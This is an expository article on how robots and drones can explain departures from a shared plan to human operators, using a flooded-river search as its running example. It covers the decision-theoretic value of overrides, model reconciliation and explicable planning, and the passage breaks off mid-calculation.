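# Explaining a robot's change of plan to its human partner

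## What a plan deviation is and what the human partner must decide

Robots and drones that work with people usually follow a plan that both sides know, such as searching a stretch of river, carrying a box across a warehouse, or photographing a road and returning home. Many can also change the plan on their own while carrying it out. A plan deviation is robot behaviour that departs from the plan its human partner believes it is following. The human partner supervises the robot or works beside it, and can accept, question or override what it does. A partner who works from a distance is usually called an operator. Overriding means cancelling the robot's choice by ordering another action or taking manual control. Research on how a robot might explain its deviations draws on robotics, automated planning (the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions to reach a goal) and human factors (the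 study of how people work with machines).

### A drone leaves its sector

Suppose a river has flooded overnight and a man is missing. Firefighters mark three sectors on a map, A, B and C in order downstream, and send one drone to each. A single operator monitors all three from a vehicle a kilometre away. Her screen shows the drones' positions on a map and a narrow video feed from each. Fourteen minutes into the flight, with about half of Sector B searched, the B drone leaves its sector without sending a message and heads for the outside of a bend in Sector C. Its feed shows brown water, then branches.

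*Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes a similar set-up, developed with emergency responders, including firefighters in South Bend, Indiana. In this system, DroneResponse, each drone runs a vision model on its camera images. When the model's confidence in a sighting passes a threshold, the drone raises an alert and switches from searching to tracking. The responders also know that people in the river tend to end up caught against obstructions or tangled in tree roots on outer banks. So a drone that heads for the trees on a bend may be going to the right place.

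Time is short for both the person in the water and the drone. Drowning can cause disability or death within five to ten minutes, according to *Design and Control of the "QuadBoat"* (2026), which describes a water rescue robot. *Multimodal Interaction with Multiple Co-located Drones in Search and Rescue Missions* (2016) assumes 25 minutes of flight for a small search quadrotor, which would leave the B drone eleven minutes.

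The operator can accept the move, check the video, ask the drone what it is doing, or override it. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* provides a useful way to estimate the effort each option takes. It divides the effort of dealing with a robot into four parts: selecting which robot to attend to, acquiring the context (working out what situation it is in), planning what it should do, and expressing that plan as commands.

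Accepting takes almost no effort at first, but if the drone is wrong, half a sector is left unsearched. Checking the video requires selection and context, and is harder than it sounds. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) showed recorded drone missions to crowd workers. The workers' most common complaint was that things happened too fast, and some lost track as they moved their eyes between map and video. Asking takes time to put a question and read the answer, and works only if the drone can answer. Overriding takes one click, but doing it well requires all four parts, since the operator needs somewhere better to send the drone.

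Olsen and Goodrich give no times in seconds, so this example uses round numbers. If the drone flies at 10 metres a second and the operator hesitates for thirty seconds before calling it back, it has gone 300 metres and needs another thirty seconds to return, which uses one of the eleven minutes. A recall in the first few seconds saves most of that minute, but it also takes the only camera off the missing man if he is there.

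Agrawal and colleagues also let the operator intervene less drastically, by giving the drone information it lacks, such as the rescue boat's real arrival time, or by changing its permissions so that it must ask before it starts tracking. To choose sensibly among these interventions, she needs some idea of why the drone moved.

### Why robots leave the plan

Aha and Coman (2017), in *The AI Rebellion*, call machines that do this "rebel agents" and define them as AI agents that can object to or reject the goals or courses of action that others assign to them. They use "rebellion" for anything from reluctance to refusal. The term does not imply hostility, and the agent normally shares the goals of the person it refuses. Dannenhauer, Floyd and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Rebel Behavior in Goal Reasoning Agents*, list six reasons why such an agent might reject or change a goal. The table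 pairs their examples with river counterparts and adds two kinds of error that their list omits.

| Reason | Example in the literature | Flooded-river counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Information the human lacks | A robot helping to carry a box sees a hazard behind its human partner and stops | The camera has picked up a man in the branches |
| Too many tasks | A robot mapping an area for a supervisor declines a teammate's request to move an obstacle | The boat crew has sent the same drone to look at a stranded car |
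| Ethical conflict | Someone orders a robot to harm a person | The search line passes low over people on a roof, whom the rotor wash could knock off |
| Impossible goal | The battery is too low, or an obstacle blocks the way | The charge will not cover the rest of Sector B |
| Violated task constraint | The delivery address lies outside the permitted area | Part of Sector B lies in a hospital's no-fly zone |
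| Safety | A drone would have to fly too fast among trees to arrive on time | The last strip of Sector B runs between power lines |
| Sensing error | A drone takes a ball for a person and tracks it | The man in the branches is a buoy |
| Planning error | A program acts on a bad assumption | The route relies on a map from before the flood |

The six reasons overlap. Aha and Coman argue that a refusal usually stems from some difference in access to information, and they count the agent's own motivations and memories as information. On that view, a low battery is also information that the robot has and the person lacks. Many deviations would therefore stop looking strange if the robot told the operator one missing fact.

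This does not hold for the last two rows. A drone that mistakes a buoy for a man also has "information" the operator lacks, but the information is false. Seen from the vehicle on the hill, its icon moves just as it would towards a man. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018) reviews 52 studies of how people deal with robot failures and reports that people sometimes mistake intended but unexpected behaviour for a malfunction. When something has gone wrong, the link from symptom to cause is often unclear even to trained roboticists. The review also reports that robots in the field often average no more than a few hours between failures.

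Working pilots report the same mixture. Grindley, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding automation surprise*, interviewed nine pilots of medium and large drones, each about one intervention the pilot had started and one the system had prompted. Of the nine that pilots started, three were to avoid bad weather and three dealt with a fault the system had not yet reported. Two more corrected a user's input error, so an aircraft that seems to be off the plan may be following a mistyped instruction. Of the nine that the system prompted, four began with a failed air data sensor. The interviews show that a pilot is sometimes right to step in before the system reports a problem. They cannot show how common each cause is, because they cover only nine pilots recalling flights that ended without a crash.

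### One track, several readings

Dannenhauer and colleagues use the example of a delivery drone whose remote operator cannot see the ground. The drone is ordered to take a package to a dropoff point and return to the start, and a large body of water lies on the way. In the simple version, the drone flies straight there and back, so nobody needs an explanation.

Now suppose the drone's planner treats flying over water as dangerous, but the operator doesn't know this. The drone delivers the package by a slightly longer route that avoids the water. It has followed its own plan throughout and deviated only from the plan the operator expected. If the operator asks why it didn't fly over the water, it is enough to answer that doing so is too dangerous. Researchers call this a contrastive explanation, meaning one that explains why the robot did what it did instead of the particular thing the person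 expected.

In the third version, the operator knows about the water rule but still cannot make sense of the drone's behaviour. At the water's edge, the drone detects a large fire across its path, turns, and goes round the water clockwise instead. After the delivery, its fuel is lower than expected, and the only feasible way home is over the water, which breaks the one rule the operator had learned. A map of the route shows none of these reasons. The authors point out that an onlooker could reasonably conclude that the drone had collected a second package where it turned and dropped it off near the top of the water. A navigation fault would explain the route about as well. A correct explanation has to include both the fire and the fuel shortage, in that order, because an operator who asks why the drone did not cross the water as soon as it met the fire needs to know that the fuel shortage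 came to light only later.

In the last version, the drone comes upon a car crash, stops its delivery, and airlifts the driver to a nearby hospital (the authors concede that current drones may not be able to do this). Carrying a person uses so much fuel that the drone can no longer make the delivery, so it goes home.

Montese (2026) writes in *Explaining Agent Intentions* that it is hard to infer an agent's reasons from its observed behaviour alone, and that existing methods often assume a single goal or a set of independent goals. The delivery drone in the third version doesn't fit that assumption, because it weighs getting home against staying off the water.

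These are thought experiments, and Dannenhauer and colleagues tested nothing on operators. In every version the drone is right about its surroundings, including the fire, so an operator who accepted whatever it did would get a good result each time. With a faulty heat sensor, the same drone would still explain its detour by saying that a large fire was blocking its path, and with the same apparent confidence. The explanation describes what the drone's software has registered. To decide whether to go along with it, the operator needs something she can check.

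### What the operator needs to know

A short message about a change of plan can easily blur the robot's intent with the consequences of the change. Intent is what the robot is now trying to achieve and what it will do next. Consequences are how the change will affect the mission, for better or worse, whether in delay, risk, fuel or ground left unsearched. In the car crash example, an operator who hears that the drone is taking an injured driver to hospital knows its intent, but does not yet know one consequence, that the package will never arrive. In the river search, "tracking a possible person at the bend" gives intent, while "Half of Sector B will stay unsearched on this battery" gives a consequence and might prompt the operator to send the A drone across instead of calling the B drone back.

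Both feed into situation awareness, which Agrawal and colleagues divide into the standard three levels: knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The moving icon shows the operator that the drone has left Sector B, which is the first level, and very little else. When automation behaves unexpectedly and the operator lacks the other two levels, they are left wondering what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Grindley and colleagues, following older aviation research, call this automation surprise.

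How soon she notices depends on how often she looks. Olsen and Goodrich first define neglect tolerance as the time a robot can go without attention before its effectiveness falls below an acceptable minimum. In their experiments users often stepped in before that point, and much sooner if they did not trust the robot, so they also propose measuring the time up to the user's next instruction. For a supervisor the idea comes down to how long a person is willing to leave the robot unattended before checking on it. It sets a limit on how many robots one person can run. With neglect tolerance NT and interaction effort IE (roughly, the time each intervention takes), the number is

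(NT + IE) / IE.

If the river operator can leave each drone alone for 100 seconds and needs 20 seconds to deal with it, she could in principle manage six. If she becomes nervous and looks back after 40 seconds, she could manage only three, so her three drones take up all her attention. These times are again invented, and the formula overestimates how many robots she can manage because the effort per robot grows as robots are added.

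All of this should produce appropriate reliance, which means accepting the robot's choice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. If the man is in the branches and the operator recalls the drone, that is disuse, the rejection of automation that would have done the task well. She over-relies on the drone if it has found a buoy and she lets it circle there until the battery runs down. Experience does not always prevent over-reliance. In the study by Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, five of seven people with drone experience accepted a drone's false claim that it had found a person. A more convincing message can reduce disuse and increase over-reliance at once, so the number of operators who accept a deviation is a poor measure of whether the explanation helped them.

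### Before, during and after

A robot can explain itself before, during or after an action. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) cites earlier work that proposes choosing among these times based on how much attention the listener is paying.

A briefing before the mission can keep some deviations from surprising the human partner. If the delivery drone's operator had heard about the water rule before take-off, the second version of the story would have raised no questions. But *Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019) argues that communicating everything at the start is impractical for complex tasks, and proposes a method that breaks the explanation into parts and delivers them as the plan unfolds. *Rebel agents that adapt to goal expectation failures* (2020) adds that the need to deviate is not always known in advance. For example, nobody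 could have told the river operator at take-off that the B drone would find something at minute fourteen.

Explaining a change of plan afterwards is easier in one respect, because the person has seen how things turned out and can sometimes work backwards from that. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) gives the example of a robot that gets through a corridor its human partner believed was full of rubble. Having watched it pass, the person can infer that the rubble was not there, so the robot no longer has to explain that. The drawback is that questions can accumulate during the run. Dannenhauer and colleagues warn that a person who faces tens or hundreds of them afterwards may skip them, label the robot untrustworthy and stop using it.

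During the run there is less time to explain, and nobody knows the outcome yet. The link may also be too poor to carry an explanation. Dannenhauer and colleagues see a further risk that operators will start to query even small variations that make no difference to the mission. They still favour correcting misunderstandings as they arise, and suggest that the drone could offer a proactive explanation, given without being asked, when its behaviour is likely to look wrong. Only an explanation during the run can help the operator on the hill affect what happens to the man in the river. A debriefing an hour later might persuade her that the drone was right to leave Sector B, but she will already have let it go or called it back.

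## Why an unexplained deviation invites an override

When the B drone turns towards the bend, its software has registered a shape in the branches, but the operator sees only an icon moving the wrong way and a feed of brown water. *Cognitive Models Predicting Surprise in Robot Operators* (Reitter, Xu and colleagues) traces many misunderstandings between robots and operators to gaps like this one. The robot may have information it doesn't display, but a person can also sometimes read a video feed more accurately than computer vision does. So the operator has some reason to doubt the drone even if it has never failed her.

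An operator who doesn't know why the drone turned has to explain the turn with what she does know. Honig and Oron-Gilad found that people sometimes mistake intended but unexpected behaviour for a malfunction. Dannenhauer and colleagues point out that operators who know a drone can change its own goals may also be quicker to blame a change of goal for anything unexpected. An ordinary detour round a power line can then look as if the drone has given up the search.

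Such suspicions persist because robots do sometimes go wrong. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) covers sixteen real-world search-and-rescue missions. One operator recalled an emergency stop after a Spot, a four-legged robot, walked on top of another. Operators who could only watch, not intervene, sometimes reacted emotionally, although some gradually accepted that the robots might not need them.

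Calling the B drone back is cautious in that the operator knows it will return to Sector B and the search will go on as briefed. If she accepts the move, she is taking a chance on something she cannot see, and the longer she thinks about it, the further the drone has to fly back. Reitter and colleagues expect the damage to outlast this decision, with surprised operators losing trust and ending up micro-managing the robot, which wastes its autonomy. They wrote this before finishing their experiment, so it is a premise rather than a finding.

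### Disuse and misuse

The usual terms for bad decisions about automation date from 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley distinguished disuse from use, misuse and abuse. Use means voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can make people monitor badly. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a job without due regard for how people will perform afterwards, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product. Abuse can encourage both misuse and disuse. A fire service arguably comes close to abuse if it gives one person three drones that silently change their plans.

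Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and say they often arise because designers ignore how rare the target is. Suppose a drone's camera passes 200 floating objects, one of which is the missing man. Its vision model recognises a person 95% of the time and mistakes debris for a person only 2% of the time. Because almost all the objects are debris, on average about four in five of the drone's departures from its sector will still be false alarms. An operator who has already chased three buoys may override the next departure without waiting to hear the reason.

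*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a US Army Research Laboratory report, treats disuse and misuse as failures of rational choice. A rational person relies on an automated aid when doing so maximises gains or minimises losses. Disuse is failing to rely on it in those cases, and misuse is relying on it when ignoring it would be better. Judged by what the operator could know at the time, some recalls that turn out to be mistaken were still rational. She may call back a drone that had found the man, and he is no better off for her having good reasons. But if the evidence she had favoured a recall, her judgement was sound. In that case she needed more information, and urging her to trust the drone more would be the wrong remedy.

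The same framework also allows for less rational causes. People compare how reliable they think the aid is with their own reliability, which they tend to overrate. Heavy penalties for failure can add to this, since people who badly want to succeed make the effort to do the job by hand. Dzindolet and colleagues mention Gulf War soldiers who said in interviews that they had turned off their automated systems, and suggest that disuse may be a bigger problem than misuse in combat. The same could well be true in a flood rescue. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists past errors and a lack of interpretability among the reasons people distrust machines, and a silent drone gives its operator no way to interpret what it does.

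### The river decision in numbers

All the figures in this calculation are illustrative. Suppose that accepting a sound deviation gains 10 points, accepting a faulty one loses 30, and overriding gives 0. The first two figures measure how much better or worse the mission goes than it would if the operator recalled the drone. If *p* is the chance that the deviation is sound, accepting it is worth

10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 30.

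This is above zero only if *p* is greater than 30/40, or 0.75.

Suppose that 70% of the drone's deviations are sound. Accepting one without knowing anything more is worth 40 × 0.70 − 30 = −2. The operator therefore does best to override every deviation, even though seven in ten overrides will cancel a sound one. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used the same kind of expected-value reasoning to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Their rule combines the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions with the prior chance of a failure and the error rates of the person and the machine.

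Now suppose the drone sends a message that looks credible in 90% of sound cases and 20% of faulty ones. Out of 100 deviations, 70 are sound and 30 faulty, so the operator receives credible messages about 63 sound deviations and 6 faulty ones. After a credible message, the chance that the deviation is sound is 63/69, or about 0.91. The other 31 messages come from 7 sound deviations and 24 faulty ones, so the chance is about 0.23. She should therefore accept after a credible message and override otherwise. Over the 100 deviations, she gains 630 points and loses 180, for an average net gain of 4.5 points per deviation.

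| How the operator decides | Sound deviations accepted, of 70 | Faulty deviations accepted, of 30 | Average value per deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts everything | 70 | 30 | −2 |
| Follows a message that looks credible in 90% of sound and 20% of faulty cases | 63 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Follows a message that looks credible in 90% of both | 63 | 27 | −1.8 |
| Accepts 69 deviations at random | about 48 | about 21 | −1.4 |

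A message that is equally reassuring whether or not the deviation is sound leaves the chance of soundness at 0.70, so it doesn't help the operator, and she should keep overriding. If it persuades her anyway, she is worse off than with a silent drone. She then accepts 90 deviations in 100, compared with 69 with the useful message, so an experimenter who counted only acceptances would choose the wrong message.

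The last row of the table fits the distinction between reliance loss and discrimination loss in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines reliance as how often a person follows a machine's recommendation when it differs from their own decision. Reliance loss comes from doing this too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from doing it in the wrong cases. An operator who overrides every deviation despite the useful message suffers only reliance loss, and forgoes all 4.5 points. An operator who accepts 69 deviations at random accepts the right number, but discrimination loss leaves her worse off than if she had overridden them all.

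Guo and colleagues also object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance because it treats all errors alike. In the river example, accepting a deviation that has a 0.70 chance of being sound loses 2 points on average, while accepting one after an unconvincing message loses about 21. If the drone turns out to be wrong, the usual definition counts both equally as over-reliance.

A slightly better drone would lead the same rational operator into over-reliance. If 80% of its deviations are sound, accepting everything is worth 2 points, so she should accept every deviation, including the 20% that are faulty. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls this mere compliance, since the person cannot tell correct advice from incorrect. The useful message would now raise the value from 2 points to 6 by getting her to override more often. In every hundred deviations, she would stop 16 of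 the 20 faulty ones but also recall 8 sound ones.

Reading also takes time. In *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, first presented in 1995, Horvitz and Barry (2013) accounted for that time while designing displays for NASA's Mission Control, where engineers had only moments to decide whether to continue or halt a Space Shuttle engine burn. They define the value of revealing a piece of information as the expected utility of the best action chosen with it minus that of the best action chosen without it, so the value is zero if the action stays the same. A net version also subtracts what the person loses through the delay while reviewing the information. If the river operator loses 0.1 points for each second of reading, a message that takes ten seconds to read is still worth 3.5 points, and one that takes 45 seconds is worth nothing.

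The flat rate is a simplification, because the cost of delay depends on the situation. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) defines this cost as the expected value of the best action now minus that of the best action later. While the operator reads, the drone keeps flying towards the bend. If the man is there, the delay does him no harm, but if the shape is a buoy, every second takes the camera further from the unsearched half of Sector B.

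### What the message has to contain

The message should start with intent, because the operator cannot judge the odds or the stakes until she knows what the drone is trying to do. A drone leaving Sector B might be tracking a person, going home on a low battery or avoiding a power line, and the 70% figure does not distinguish between these. In two of the dialogues that Dannenhauer and colleagues wrote for their delivery drone, the operator first asks whether it was pursuing another goal. Stated intent also gives her a prediction to test. If the drone says it will circle over the bend and then flies straight past, she knows something is wrong.

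Next, she needs a reason she can check. The useful message was worth 4.5 points because it looked credible much more often when the drone was right than when it was wrong. "Person detected" would look equally credible either way, because a drone that has mistaken a buoy for a man sends the same two words. A still image of the shape in the branches is better, since she may recognise a buoy. The simulated robot in the experiment by Reitter and colleagues gives reasons of this kind. For example, it might report a table and broken glass on the floor and say that it has planned a path around them, and the operator can compare this with the video.

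How easily the partner can check the robot's message seems to matter a good deal. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that look for security flaws in software, summarises earlier research on people who take advice from AI. That research found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Looking at one photograph is far easier than searching a river through a narrow video feed, so a message with an image has a good chance of reducing over-reliance. If checking is hard, more of the faulty deviations will pass as credible, and with the figures used here, the message is no longer worth following once 70% of them do.

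A photo can't show some reasons, such as a low battery, but the drone could send the charge reading and its recent history. The Shuttle engineers who worked with Horvitz and Barry used this kind of evidence to spot bad sensors, for instance when a reading drifted up although the quantity could physically only fall. If the river operator sees that the charge dropped from 45% to 10% in one second, she has grounds to suspect the sensor.

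Consequences affect the decision differently, by changing how sure she needs to be. Suppose the message adds that the A drone can cover the rest of Sector B. A false alarm then does less harm, say a loss of 10 instead of 30, and the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.5. She still puts the chance of soundness at 0.70, but accepting is now worth 4 points. If instead no other drone can search the rest of the sector before dark, the loss from a false alarm might be 120. The threshold then rises to about 0.92, and she should recall the drone even after a credible message, which raises her estimate only to 0.91.

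For the flooded river, the whole message might read "Tracking possible person at outer bank, image attached. Half of Sector B unsearched; A drone can cover it." Even this may be a lot for a busy operator. Horvitz and Barry cite a psychological study in which people surrounded by distractions could not hold and reason about more than two concepts at once. Agrawal and colleagues give designers questions to work through with emergency responders, including what information an explanation needs and when it might lead someone to override the drone. The second question is a useful test, because an explanation that could never lead to an override doesn't help the operator when the drone is wrong.

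### Whether operators weigh evidence this way

The calculation shows that overriding can be sensible, but not that operators override for this reason. Dzindolet and colleagues report two experiments in which 81% and 67% of participants preferred their own decisions even after feedback that the automated aid made fewer errors. They also describe work by Lee and Moray, whose participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days and could switch each part between manual and automatic control. One part failed periodically, but participants rarely changed their settings within a session, even after a failure, which looks more like habit than a fresh calculation each time.

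If operators override because they overrate their own ability, a good reason from the drone may make little difference. Horvitz and Barry warned that a designer cannot assume users combine their beliefs coherently. They proposed a second measure, the expected value of displayed information, which replaces the ideal decision-maker with a model of what the actual operator is likely to do. Suppose the river operator follows the useful message half the time, at random, and otherwise recalls the drone. The message is then worth 2.25 points instead of 4.5, and reading it is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 22 seconds. If she always recalls the drone, the message is worth nothing, however good it is.

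The conclusion also depends on the payoffs, which a rescue team might well set differently. If finding the man is worth 90 points instead of 10, with the loss still at 30, the threshold falls to 0.25, and the operator should accept nearly anything the drone does. An override can also be dangerous. On the Shuttle, halting a burn too early could force the crew to ditch in the ocean. The argument for expecting overrides is therefore strongest where a wrong deviation loses more than a right one gains and where recalling the robot is easy and safe.

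### Whether the video already shows the reason

If the operator can clearly see a man clinging to a branch, she will accept the move without being told why, and by Horvitz and Barry's measure the message is worth nothing. The message may even mislead her a little if it is based on the same picture she saw. Suppose her own look at the feed is as informative as the message and raises the chance that the move is sound to 0.91. If she then treats a credible message as independent evidence, she will put the chance at about 0.98. That is too high, because a buoy that looks like a man from that angle could have fooled both her and the drone.

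Watching video does not guarantee that people understand a robot. In an experiment in *Human Considerations In The Application Of Cognitive Decision Models For Hri*, participants watched video segments of a robot at work and had to explain what it was doing and what it would probably do next. They felt they knew the robot better with each viewing, but their accounts of its behaviour still diverged. The river operator has a harder job because she is following three robots at once. A message telling her which feed to check and what to look for could save her time even when the reason is visible on screen. Video of the river does not show reasons such as a low battery, a no-fly zone or an out-of-date map.

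## Formal methods for choosing what the robot should say

If a person's map is out of date, their robot partner's sensible route can look like a mistake. In model reconciliation, a formal method from planning research, the robot explains its plan by correcting the person's beliefs about the task that make the plan look wrong. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* contrasts this with a "soliloquy", in which the robot justifies its plan using only its own model of the task, as if the person shared it.

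### Two models and a set of corrections

A planning model consists of the facts that hold at the start, the facts that must hold at the end (the goal), and the available actions. Each action has a cost, preconditions (facts that must hold before the robot can perform it) and effects (facts that it makes true or false). The cost of a plan π in a model M, written C(π, M), is the sum of the costs of its actions, or infinity if the plan fails to reach the goal. C\*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan that reaches the goal in M, and a plan with that cost is optimal.

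Model reconciliation compares the model the robot plans with, R, to the person's model, H, which is what the person believes about the robot's task, surroundings and abilities. Suppose the robot picks a plan π that is optimal in R. If π is also optimal in H, it needs no explanation, at least for a person who can plan as well as the robot. It needs one if the person thinks there is a better plan or that π cannot work.

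An explanation E is then a set of corrections to H. Each correction adds or removes one fact and must agree with the robot's model. The explanation is complete if

C(π, H + E) = C\*(H + E).

An explanation is complete if, once the person accepts its corrections, no other plan looks better to her than the robot's. The smallest complete explanation is the one with the fewest corrections.

The original example uses Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm, which has to tuck in the arm and lower its torso before it drives or it may topple over. A person who doesn't know this sees it pick up a block, tuck its arm, drive and put the block down, and the tuck looks like wasted effort. The robot can justify the tuck with a single correction, telling the person that driving requires a tucked arm.

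The person still doesn't know that driving also requires a lowered torso, or that tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. If she later learns only the first of these facts, the plan will look faulty again, because it will seem to lack a step for lowering the torso. An explanation is called monotonic if it stays complete whatever further corrections the person receives. The smallest monotonic explanation here consists of two facts, that driving requires a tucked arm and that tucking the arm lowers the torso. With this explanation, the plan will still make sense to her if she later learns that driving requires a lowered torso.

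An operator with ten seconds to decide is probably better off with the single fact. Someone who will work with the robot all week has more use for the pair, since she will learn other facts about the robot as she goes.

### The commander's map

*Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) describes a rescue robot that has to get from point P1 to point P17 inside a damaged building. A commander outside follows it on a map from before the disaster and expects it to go through P7, P15 and P16, but it heads for P2 instead. The robot's and the commander's beliefs about the building differ in three places.

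| Place | What the commander believes | What the robot believes |
|---|---|---|
| P16 to P17 | Clear | Closed |
| P2 to P3 | Closed by fire | Clear |
| Door at P8 | Locked | Unlocked |
| P5 to P6 | Rubble that the robot can clear, at a high cost | The same |

The robot's best route runs through P2, P3, P4, P11, P13, P14 and P18 to P17. For the commander to see that it is best, the robot must tell her both that P2 to P3 is clear and that P16 to P17 is closed. If it tells her only that P2 to P3 is clear, she agrees that the route is possible but still thinks the way through P16 is better, so the robot seems to be taking a pointless detour. If it tells her only that P16 to P17 is closed, she gives up her own route, but as far as she knows the robot is about to drive into a fire.

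The robot can omit the door from its explanation. If the commander learns about the door later, her map will match the robot's, on which the route is already optimal. The two-fact explanation is therefore monotonic as well as complete.

The commander might need less explanation if she asked a narrower question. *Human-Aware Planning Revisited* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati) separates "why this plan?" from "why not that plan?". The answer to the second, a contrastive explanation, only has to show that the robot's plan works and costs less than the alternative the person named. If the commander asks why the robot doesn't clear the rubble between P5 and P6, it can reply that the way from P2 to P3 is clear. If she asks why it doesn't go through P16, she needs both facts again.

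*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats such questions as extra constraints on the planning problem. If the commander asked about P16, the robot would plan again with that route required and find that it cannot get through. The robot doesn't need a detailed model of her beliefs, but she has to ask first and name an alternative.

### Searching for the smallest explanation

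The original method finds the smallest complete explanation using A\*, a standard search algorithm, to search possible versions of the person's model. The search starts from H and makes one correction at a time. For each version, the planner finds an optimal plan and checks whether the robot's plan is equally good. Because the search tries smaller sets of corrections first, it can stop as soon as the robot's plan is optimal. It saves time by first trying corrections that involve actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the person expects.

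Three disagreements give eight possible versions of the commander's map. The uncorrected map and the three maps with one correction all fail. One of the three maps with two corrections succeeds, so the planner solves at most seven planning problems. Ten disagreements would give 1,024 versions, although the search will usually stop before visiting them all.

The smallest monotonic explanation can be found by starting with the robot's model and putting the person's errors back one at a time. The search keeps a set of errors only if the plan stays optimal under every combination of errors in that set. The robot can leave the largest such set uncorrected, but has to explain the rest. In the Fetch example, the person can go on believing that driving doesn't require a lowered torso, provided that the robot corrects her other two errors.

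There may be several smallest explanations. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory. The basic search treats all corrections equally, but it also works if designers give them different penalties. When the operator is deciding whether to override, it would make sense to give larger penalties to facts the operator cannot check. The search would then rank "the passage on your left-hand camera is clear" above a claim about a corridor that nobody can see.

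### Doing what the person expects

The robot can also avoid surprising the person by following a plan that already makes sense to her, an approach called explicable planning. In the example of the commander's map, the robot could clear the rubble between P5 and P6, since both it and the commander believe that this route works. But clearing the rubble takes a lot of effort, and she would still wonder why the robot didn't go through P16. To make this plan look best to her, the robot would have to tell her that the path from P16 to P17 is closed.

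Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, let the planner look for a compromise. Among the plans that work in the robot's model, and that look optimal to the person after the explanation, it chooses the one that minimises

|E| + α × (C(π, R) − C\*(R)).

Here |E| is the number of facts the robot explains, and the part in brackets is the extra cost of the plan compared with the robot's best. The weight α says how many facts the robot is prepared to explain in order to save one unit of cost. Take three invented options:

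| Option | Facts to explain | Extra cost | Total at α = 0.3 | Total at α = 0.8 | Total at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's best plan | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| A middle plan | 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| The plan the person expects | 0 | 4 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 8.0 |

At a weight of 0.3, talking carries a high penalty compared with driving, so the robot does what the person expects. At 0.8, it takes the middle plan and explains one fact. At 2, it follows its own best plan and explains both facts. The robot switches plans at weights of 1/3 and 1.

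In a demonstration, a Fetch robot cleared some rubble and explained one fact when the weight was low, but took its best route and explained three facts when the weight was higher. The route the supervisor expected no longer existed, so even the workable plan closest to that expectation needed some explanation. On Chakraborti and colleagues' test maps, the robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 facts, while the compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one. The fully expected plans needed no explanation but had a cost of 16, nearly three times that of the best plans.

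Sreedharan and colleagues build the same trade-off into the plan by treating each message as an action with its own cost. In their rescue example, an ordinary move costs 10. When messages cost 1 each, the robot takes its best route, which has eight moves, and sends both corrections, for a total of 82. When messages cost 100 each, that plan would cost 280, so the robot goes through the door at P8 instead, for a total of about 200. The commander learns that the door is unlocked by watching the robot open it, so the robot sends only one message, to say that P16 to P17 is closed.

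A second version of the method replaced the requirement that the plan look optimal to the commander with a penalty. The robot took the same route through the door but sent no message. This reduces communication, but the commander sees the robot heading for a door she believes is locked instead of using the passage she believes is clear, and she may well override it. Neither this method nor the formula with α accounts for the likelihood or consequences of an override, so both can make silence look better than it is.

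The case for expected behaviour is strongest when the detour is short and communication is difficult. Chakraborti and colleagues mention a robot in a collapsed building with little bandwidth. In the flooded river, the expected plan is for the B drone to finish its sector. If the man is in the branches, he may die because the drone carries on, and a team that weighed this risk realistically would want the drone to go to him and explain the change. Expected behaviour also keeps information from people who could use it. A commander who never hears that P2 to P3 is clear can't send a second team that way.

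### Letting early actions explain later ones

A robot's first actions can change what a person expects it to do next. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (Hanni and Zhang, 2021) describes a planner that takes this into account. In the paper's example, a robot must fetch four valuables, A, B, C and D, from a burning building. Its supervisor expects it to take the shortest route, which collects D, C, A and B in that order. She doesn't know that the robot is sensitive to heat and avoids long corridors near a fire.

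The robot's most efficient plan is to collect C, D, A and B, in that order. Collecting C first lets it avoid the long hot corridor, and the supervisor may guess that it wants to keep away from the fire. But on the way to A it goes through a short passage beside the flames, which seems to contradict her guess. If the robot collects B before A, it goes round that passage too. This order is slightly less efficient, but by then the supervisor expects the robot to avoid the fire, so the detour makes sense to her.

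To predict these changes of mind, the planner keeps a probability for each model the person might hold, and updates the probabilities after every action she sees. A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the supervisor starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the robot avoids fire. A robot that avoids fire would collect C first 90% of the time, and one that doesn't would do so 30% of the time. When she sees it collect C, the chance that it avoids fire rises to

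(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43.

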